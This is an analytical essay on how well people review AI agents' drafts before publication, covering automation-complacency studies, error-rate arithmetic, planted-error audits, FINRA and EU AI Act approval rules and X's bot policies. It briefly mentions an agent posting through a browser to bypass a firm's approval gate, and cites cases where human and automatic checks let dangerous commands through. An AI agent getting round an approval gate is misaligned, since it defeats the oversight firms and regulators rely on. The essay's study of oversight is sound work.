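Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over routine work, its supervisor practises less and loses the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Frequent approval requests also encourage quick, automatic answers. Developers may treat those approvals as evidence of good work and use them to train new models, which then get better at producing things that tired people accept.

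Their paper reviews earlier research and user reports, and doesn't test the whole chain in an experiment. The first step draws on a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

The best reply, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss, is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give this some support, since participants nearly doubled their catch rate after one round of feedback. A gradual loss of skill also can't explain why people missed errors in their first hour with Magentic-UI, and they may just have been bad at the task.

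Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine leaves the user to judge the results, while an agent asks the user to authorise a long series of actions. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn to supervise them. Their argument is more convincing for an agent that edits hundreds of files than for one that writes a two-sentence social-media post.

Whether reviewers adapt probably depends on whether they find out about their mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants about theirs, but a curator who approves "Scientists have proved that octopuses dream" may never hear about the mistake, because few readers will look up the article. She could repeat it for years while approving posts faster. Even with feedback, participants in the experiment remained overconfident, and their average confidence on tasks with silent errors fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of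 5.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They could also rotate the work, ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, and have them regularly do the job without AI. Organisations could also make sure that no one who benefits from an approval gives it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate their staff.

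An aquarium could adopt several of these ideas with little effort. For example, the curator could stay in practice by writing one post a month herself, directly from an article.

### Advertising experiments

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied a task much closer to social posting. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent, without telling them which. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose pictures and send messages, but only a person could submit an ad. This gave the experiment an approval gate, although it wasn't designed to study one.

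The teams produced 11,024 ads. People working with AI made 50% more ads each than people working with another person. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures slightly lower. The human-AI teams' ads were also more similar to one another.

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on X, where they appeared nearly five million times. Ads with better-rated text got more clicks, but the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

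None of these results show how well reviewers catch errors. Ju and Aral planted no errors, and the raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging" but were not asked whether it was true. An ad that misstated the report's main finding could have scored highly and attracted many clicks.

People in the AI teams made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. The AI might have written well, people might have asked it to make the changes, or they might have stopped checking. As with Claude Code's approval rate, we can't tell which from this number. The closest thing to an error count is the eight submitted ads that Ju and Aral removed before the test on X because the ads might have broken rules on violence, sex or drugs.

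*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) comes closer to measuring how well people find errors in marketing. It describes a review of 120 AI-made video ads for 20 products. AI judges flag places where an ad doesn't match the seller's product data, such as a wrong label or claim, and a person decides what to do about each one.

In one run, only two people reviewed ads without seeing the automated judges' findings. Comparing this run with runs where reviewers saw the findings could show whether the findings help people spot faults or whether people just agree with the machine. According to the paper, settling the question would take more reviewers.

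### How many errors get published

The number of errors that reach the public depends on how much an agent writes, how often it is wrong and how well the reviewer reads:

published errors = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The table applies this to the aquarium, with three drafts a week, and to an agency with ten clients and five posts a week for each. The rates are invented.

| Situation | Drafts a year | Error rate | Catch rate | Published errors |
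|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium, good reviewer | 156 | 10% | 80% | 3 |
| Aquarium, weaker reviewer | 156 | 10% | 40% | 9 |
| Agency, good reviewer | 2,600 | 10% | 80% | 52 |
| Agency, weaker reviewer | 2,600 | 10% | 40% | 156 |
| Agency, better agent and inattentive reviewer | 2,600 | 2% | 20% | 42 |
| The same, with three times the volume | 7,800 | 2% | 20% | 125 |

The agency publishes more errors than the aquarium, even though its reviewer is better, because it publishes so many more posts. This volume may also reduce the share of errors its reviewer catches, if reviewers tire as Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

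The last two rows bear on Mitchell and colleagues' argument. Suppose a better agent makes the reviewer so complacent that she catches 20% of errors instead of 80%. The agency still publishes fewer errors than before, 42 instead of 52, because the agent makes so few. But if the agency uses the time it saves to publish three times as many posts, the number of published errors rises to 125.

A reviewer can catch more errors by rejecting more drafts, but some of those will be good:

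wrongly rejected drafts = drafts × (1 − error rate) × wrong-rejection rate

Suppose the agency's weaker reviewer catches 40% of errors and rejects 5% of good drafts, or 117 a year. She then becomes stricter, catching 80% of errors but rejecting 20% of good drafts, or 468 a year. She prevents 104 more errors a year but sends back 351 more good drafts. At ten minutes each, reworking those drafts takes nearly 60 hours. That extra work is well worth doing if the errors are wrong prices, but not if they are slightly clumsy jokes.

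As the agent improves, being stricter means sending back more good drafts for each error prevented. At an error rate of 1%, the same change would prevent about ten errors and send back 386 more good drafts, or about 37 for each error. A reviewer will be tempted to be less strict, and she may well be right to do so for routine posts.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers miss the same drafts, as with the aquarium's curator and her colleague. If two reviewers each catch 40% of the agency's 260 faulty drafts and their misses are unrelated, about 94 drafts get past both.

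Errors differ in difficulty, though. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 75% of the silent errors in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Suppose half of the agency's errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching an easy one and a 10% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 40% overall. The first reviewer catches most of the easy errors and leaves mainly hard ones, which the second is likely to miss too. Together they let 117 errors through instead of 94, even if they never discuss the drafts.

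In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped six of those 116, but would have stopped about 16 if they had been as good at catching them as the other dangerous commands. Adding a human reviewer to the automatic check would thus have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

AI reviewers can also share blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. Every system missed the other seven, all of which involved information Litvak had deleted from the paper. The experiment didn't count false alarms, so the combined list of objections might be very long.

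Readers of a post have the same trouble noticing what is missing, such as the "might" in the octopus article. It would therefore be more useful to give the second reader the article and ask her what the post leaves out, without telling her that a colleague has approved the draft.

### From code and web answers to short posts

A post is easier to review than a program because the reviewer can read all of it in a few seconds and needs no technical training to understand it. But a programmer can run the code to see what happens, whereas a curator has no similar test for whether a joke will offend the town's fishermen.

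The web-agent studies are the closest match for factual errors, since participants compared a short answer with its source pages. In the most careful of the three, they spent almost four minutes on each answer and caught 54% of the wrong ones. Few social-media reviewers will spend that long on a post. The participants also knew they were looking for mistakes, and half of the answers were wrong, whereas a curator whose agent is usually right has less reason to be suspicious.

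However, the researchers chose questions that nobody could check from a single screenshot. The octopus post can be checked against one paragraph of one article. A curator who sees that paragraph beside the draft could well do better than 54%, while one who reads only the draft will probably do worse.

An organisation with no figures of its own could reasonably guess that its reviewers catch about half of silent factual errors. They should catch far more of the faults that anyone would notice, such as a chatbot's offer to write another headline, provided that somebody reads to the end. None of these experiments tested off-brand content. People who know an organisation well may be good at spotting it, but nobody has measured this.

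The finding on confidence probably carries over best to social-media posts, because it doesn't seem specific to code. People who had missed an error were often sure of their work. A manager therefore learns little by asking a reviewer whether she reads every post carefully, because she will sincerely say yes even if she has missed errors.

The manager could measure how often the curator catches errors by planting some. Once a month, a colleague at the aquarium could add a faulty draft to the queue, modelled on mistakes the agent has really made. The curator should know that this happens but not when, and the results should be used to improve the process, not to grade her. If she caught nine of the twelve drafts in a year, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. If an agency planted two a week for a year and its reviewers caught half of them, the range would be narrower,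 at about 40% to 60%.

The publishing software must block any draft planted to test the reviewer, even after the reviewer approves it. A colleague should test this on a private account first, because if the block fails, the first planted draft the reviewer misses will appear as a false post on the aquarium's public feed.

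## Rules that require or reward human approval

The aquarium's curator reviews posts because her employer wants her to. American brokerage firms have less choice, because their regulator requires a qualified person to approve many posts before the public sees them. Since August 2026, EU law has rewarded review by letting organisations leave the AI label off certain AI-written text only if a person has properly checked it. X has its own rules for automated accounts.

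One post can fall under all three rules. A small American brokerage with customers in Ireland might have an agent write this post for its X account on Monday and schedule it for Thursday at nine: "Irish inflation has fallen to 2%, and savings rates will follow. Move your cash into our bond fund today." The agent's source reported only a forecast that inflation would fall to 2% next year. The post also doesn't mention that a bond fund can lose money.

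### Which posts a brokerage has to approve

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, covers advertising. The rule applies to written messages that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors (more or less the general public) within 30 days. A registered principal, who is licensed to supervise part of a firm's business, must approve each message before the firm uses it.

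A principal who approves an advert must hold a licence that covers the product. According to FINRA's published answers to firms' questions, a principal whose licence covers only mutual funds and variable insurance contracts can't approve an advert for a business development company, a different kind of investment fund. In most posting tools, the approver is whoever the administrator picks.

A principal doesn't have to approve general market commentary or other messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. So if the agent left out the sentence about the bond fund, the brokerage could publish the false claim about inflation without advance approval. The claim would still break the rule's ban on false statements, but the firm could supervise it like ordinary letters and emails, which nobody has to read before they go out.

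FINRA doesn't require advance approval for posts on an "online interactive electronic forum". It separates static content, which usually stays up for a long time, from interactive content, which is part of a live conversation. A reply to a customer's question is clearly interactive. A scheduled post is harder to classify, because only the firm can change it but anyone can comment on it. FINRA gives "social media status updates" as an example of interactive posts, but a sales message queued days earlier is hardly live conversation, so a cautious firm would get it approved first.

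A post that waits in a queue for three days needs a principal's approval, but a reply that an agent writes in two seconds doesn't. This distinction made sense when people typed the replies, since nobody can hold a conversation if a principal has to approve each sentence. It makes less sense for an agent that can write thousands of replies a day.

A brokerage in its first year as a FINRA member would also have to send the post to FINRA at least ten business days before publishing it.

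### Approval records and the M1 Finance case

For each retail message, the brokerage must keep a copy and record the dates of first and last use, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval. If no principal approved it beforehand, the brokerage must record who prepared or distributed it. An agent isn't a person, so the brokerage would presumably have to name whoever ran it. The brokerage must also record the source of any chart or statistical table, but the rule doesn't require this for a figure in a sentence, such as "2%".

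In 2024, FINRA fined the brokerage M1 Finance $850,000 over influencers' posts that the firm hadn't reviewed or approved beforehand and hadn't kept copies of. M1 had paid about 1,700 influencers a flat fee for every customer who opened and funded an account through their links. Between January 2020 and April 2023, they helped bring in more than 39,400 accounts. One influencer told followers that they could repay margin loans, which investors take out against their holdings, whenever they liked. But the firm could demand more collateral at any time and sell a customer's investments without contacting them. M1 settled without admitting or denying the findings.

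People wrote these posts, but a firm that let an agent publish unreviewed adverts would break the same rule. FINRA says firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI generated them. The fine works out at about $22 per new account, which doesn't look like much of a deterrent. Only part of it was for skipping approval, since it also covered the misleading claims and the lack of a supervision system.

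### FINRA's proposal to drop compulsory approval

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposed ending the requirement that a principal approve every promotional message before use. Each firm would instead set out in writing which messages need advance approval. It would have to consider, among other things, how complex the product is, whether the message recommends it, how qualified the writer is and what problems the firm has had before. The proposal would also remove the distinction between static and interactive posts.

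FINRA's reasons are partly that AI agents can write more text, and faster, than principals can comfortably read, and that some firms also want to use AI to review it. FINRA also argues that a post's risk depends on much more than whether it is interactive, since an unqualified influencer with a financial interest can mislead people either way.

Firms that don't review everything beforehand would have to train their staff, monitor what goes out and keep evidence that they followed their procedures. They would remain fully responsible for the content. This is reasonable for a post announcing holiday opening hours. But each firm would judge the risk of its own advertising, and a firm that wants to post a lot has a reason to find most of it harmless. Thursday's post should still go to a principal under any sensible procedure, because it tells people to move their savings.

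The comment period on FINRA's proposal ended on 11 September 2026. When FINRA published the proposal, the rule had not changed since 2019. Advance approval remains compulsory until a change takes effect. A separate proposal that FINRA had already filed with the SEC concerns performance projections, not approval.

### The EU's choice between a label and a review

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to disclose that AI generated or altered text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation doesn't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

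The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave makers of existing AI systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it didn't postpone the duty of organisations that publish the text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that the duty covers text written before 2 August but published on or after that date. An agency might therefore have broken the law in August with posts it had scheduled in July.

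The law can also apply to organisations outside the EU if they expect people in the EU to see the text, as a brokerage with Irish customers surely does. It covers the organisation that decides whether and how to use the AI, not the employee who clicks "approve". A company that hires an advertising agency and has no say in whether the agency uses AI isn't covered as a user of the AI.

"Public interest" is a broad category that includes politics, public health, the environment, and economic or scientific developments that people may debate. The Commission gives the example of a storm warning on a weather service's social media profile. Ordinary advertising, such as an aquarium's post saying "Come and meet our octopus", is not covered unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The aquarium's post about the city's harbour-water plan would be covered.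 A post saying "Scientists have proved that octopuses dream" might or might not be.

The brokerage's post mixes economic news with an advert. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives market commentary on investment issues, published without substantive human review, as an example of text that needs a label. The post's sentence about inflation is such commentary, so the brokerage would be wise to treat the whole post as covered by the labelling rule. If the brokerage deleted the sales pitch, the post would no longer need a principal's approval in America, but the case for labelling it in Europe would be stronger.

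### What the Commission accepts as review

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text, including its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Checking only the spelling, having an editorial policy or approving the text after a quick glance doesn't count. Review by another AI system doesn't count either, even if that system is good at catching factual errors.

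Two principals would press the same button in a posting tool even if they had checked different things. One who opened the source, corrected the claim about inflation and then approved the post would clearly qualify for the European exception. Another who checked only that the post names the firm and carries a risk warning would not, although that check could produce a complete approval record under FINRA's rule.

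Under the guidelines, the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change to a post between the editor's approval and publication. The firm then needs to have the post reviewed again or label it. Software that ties each approval to an exact version of the post would show whether the text had changed after approval.

Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Their contact details should be easy for the public to find and can be listed in a website's terms and conditions.

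These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July and planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready.

The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories promise to have suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication and to ensure that someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Those that don't sign must show in another way that their arrangements are adequate. In *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), DLA Piper expects the exception to be most useful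 to organisations that document who reviewed a text and against which policy.

Companies that break the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a brokerage with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

The brokerage could skip the review by labelling the post. It could then publish the false claim about inflation without breaking Article 50(4), although other laws on misleading advertising might still apply. Because a label takes seconds and a proper review takes several minutes, the exception encourages review only among organisations that dislike the label, which probably include newspapers. A firm whose followers don't care who writes its posts may well choose the label every time.

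### X's warnings and its written rules

The May 2026 version of X's developer guidelines allows automated accounts that post news, weather and quotes on a schedule, because they are informative and don't mention people uninvited. But X's public statements that year suggested that a person has to be present. In February the company warned accounts with no human "tapping on the screen", and in July it removed 42,000 automated reply accounts.

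The guidelines require an automated account to carry an "Automated" label, state in its profile that it is a bot and who runs it, and link to an account that a person manages. It may post only through X's official API. An agent that posts by controlling a browser risks permanent suspension, which gives the brokerage another reason to prevent agents from using a browser to bypass its approval gate.

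The guidelines are stricter about replies. An automated account may reply only to someone who has engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. The July removals are therefore consistent with the guidelines and are not evidence that X objects to scheduled posts. The February warning is harder to reconcile with the guidelines because, taken literally, it would cover a weather bot that they permit.

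The guidelines are also unclear about whether the brokerage needs X's permission. One part requires X's approval before anyone launches "AI-Generated Content & Replies", but the closing list of dos and don'ts mentions approval only for AI-generated replies. The brokerage should ask X before it connects the agent. X's permission would cover the use of an agent but would not count as approval of Thursday's post.

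Whether a person taps a screen to publish a post is a poor test of whether they reviewed it. A person can publish fifty drafts by hand without reading any of them. A principal who spends ten minutes correcting a post on Monday, then has the software publish it at nine on Thursday, would fail the test despite having reviewed the post.

### Thursday's post under each rule

| Question | FINRA Rule 2210 | EU Article 50(4) | X's written guidelines |
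|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve this post? | Yes, if it counts as static, because it promotes a fund | No, if the firm labels it | No, though X may have to approve the use of AI |
| Is a quick click enough? | It can produce a complete record, but the firm still answers for the content | No, the reviewer must check the facts | Nobody has to click |
| What if an AI assistant rewrites it on Wednesday? | The principal should approve the new version | The firm needs a new review or a label | The guidelines set no extra step |
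| What if a careful reviewer misses the false inflation claim? | The post still breaks the rule | The exception should still apply | The automation rules don't cover ordinary factual mistakes |

The rules treat honest mistakes differently, as the last row shows. FINRA can penalise the firm for a misleading post even if the principal fully followed the approval procedure. The European exception depends on how the reviewer worked, so it should still apply after a mistake that a competent fact-checker could have made.

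### How well do approved messages comply?

Rule 2210 doesn't require a principal to open the source or spend any particular time on a draft. Firms must send some of their communications to FINRA's advertising department, and a principal has to approve each one first. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff found that 24% of the 4,501 communications filed before use and 10% of the 172,898 filed afterwards didn't comply with its standards. If firms followed the rule, principals had approved roughly 18,000 communications that they should have sent back.

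The figures cover all kinds of advertising, not only social posts, and a communication can fail because of a missing disclosure as well as a false claim. They also leave out the drafts that principals rejected, so they can't be used to calculate the share of faulty drafts that principals catch. But they come from real work by licensed reviewers, so they are a useful addition to the experiments with programmers and web agents.

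New firms did far worse than the rest. FINRA's staff found problems in 69% of the 1,295 communications that firms filed in their first year. Without these, the failure rate for communications filed before use would drop from 24% to about 6%. Some new firms may have filed rough drafts to learn from FINRA's comments. Even so, their principals needed the same licences as principals at other firms, so a licence evidently doesn't ensure a good review.

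### Should the rules demand more?

A name and a date don't show whether the reviewer checked the post carefully, which is a reason to require more. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved an obviously dangerous command, and each of those approvals would still have produced an acceptable record. A regulator could require the record to include the exact version approved, the sources the reviewer opened and any changes she made. Posting software could collect most of this automatically. If the brokerage later had to explain the false inflation claim, the record would show whether the principal had opened the article.

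Reviewers can open an article without reading it, though. If a rule demanded two minutes per post, some reviewers would open the draft and do something else until the time was up. Keeping detailed records would also be a greater burden for a small aquarium than for a bank.

Another objection, for news and opinion, is that a regulator that grades how editors check facts comes close to deciding what they may publish. The European guidelines partly avoid this by letting media organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures. That is probably right, although CNET's editors also had a procedure and still published errors.

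Another argument against stricter review rules is that a firm held responsible for what it publishes already has a strong reason to review it carefully. This incentive works well when somebody notices the mistake. A customer who loses money in the bond fund may complain, but few readers will look up the inflation forecast. In 2025, FINRA staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after use, and by then hardly anyone is still looking at a social-media post.

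FINRA is right that principals shouldn't have to spend the same effort on every message. But if it lets firms skip advance approval for low-risk posts, it should ask them to measure how many faults get through. FINRA already proposes "surveillance and follow-up", and a second qualified person could estimate that number by rechecking a random sample of posts. For a firm that publishes 1,000 posts a year, rechecking 50 at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours a year.

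Firms won't like creating written evidence of their own mistakes, and some would choose a lenient second reader. FINRA could reduce the temptation by treating faults that a firm finds and promptly corrects more gently than faults that FINRA discovers.
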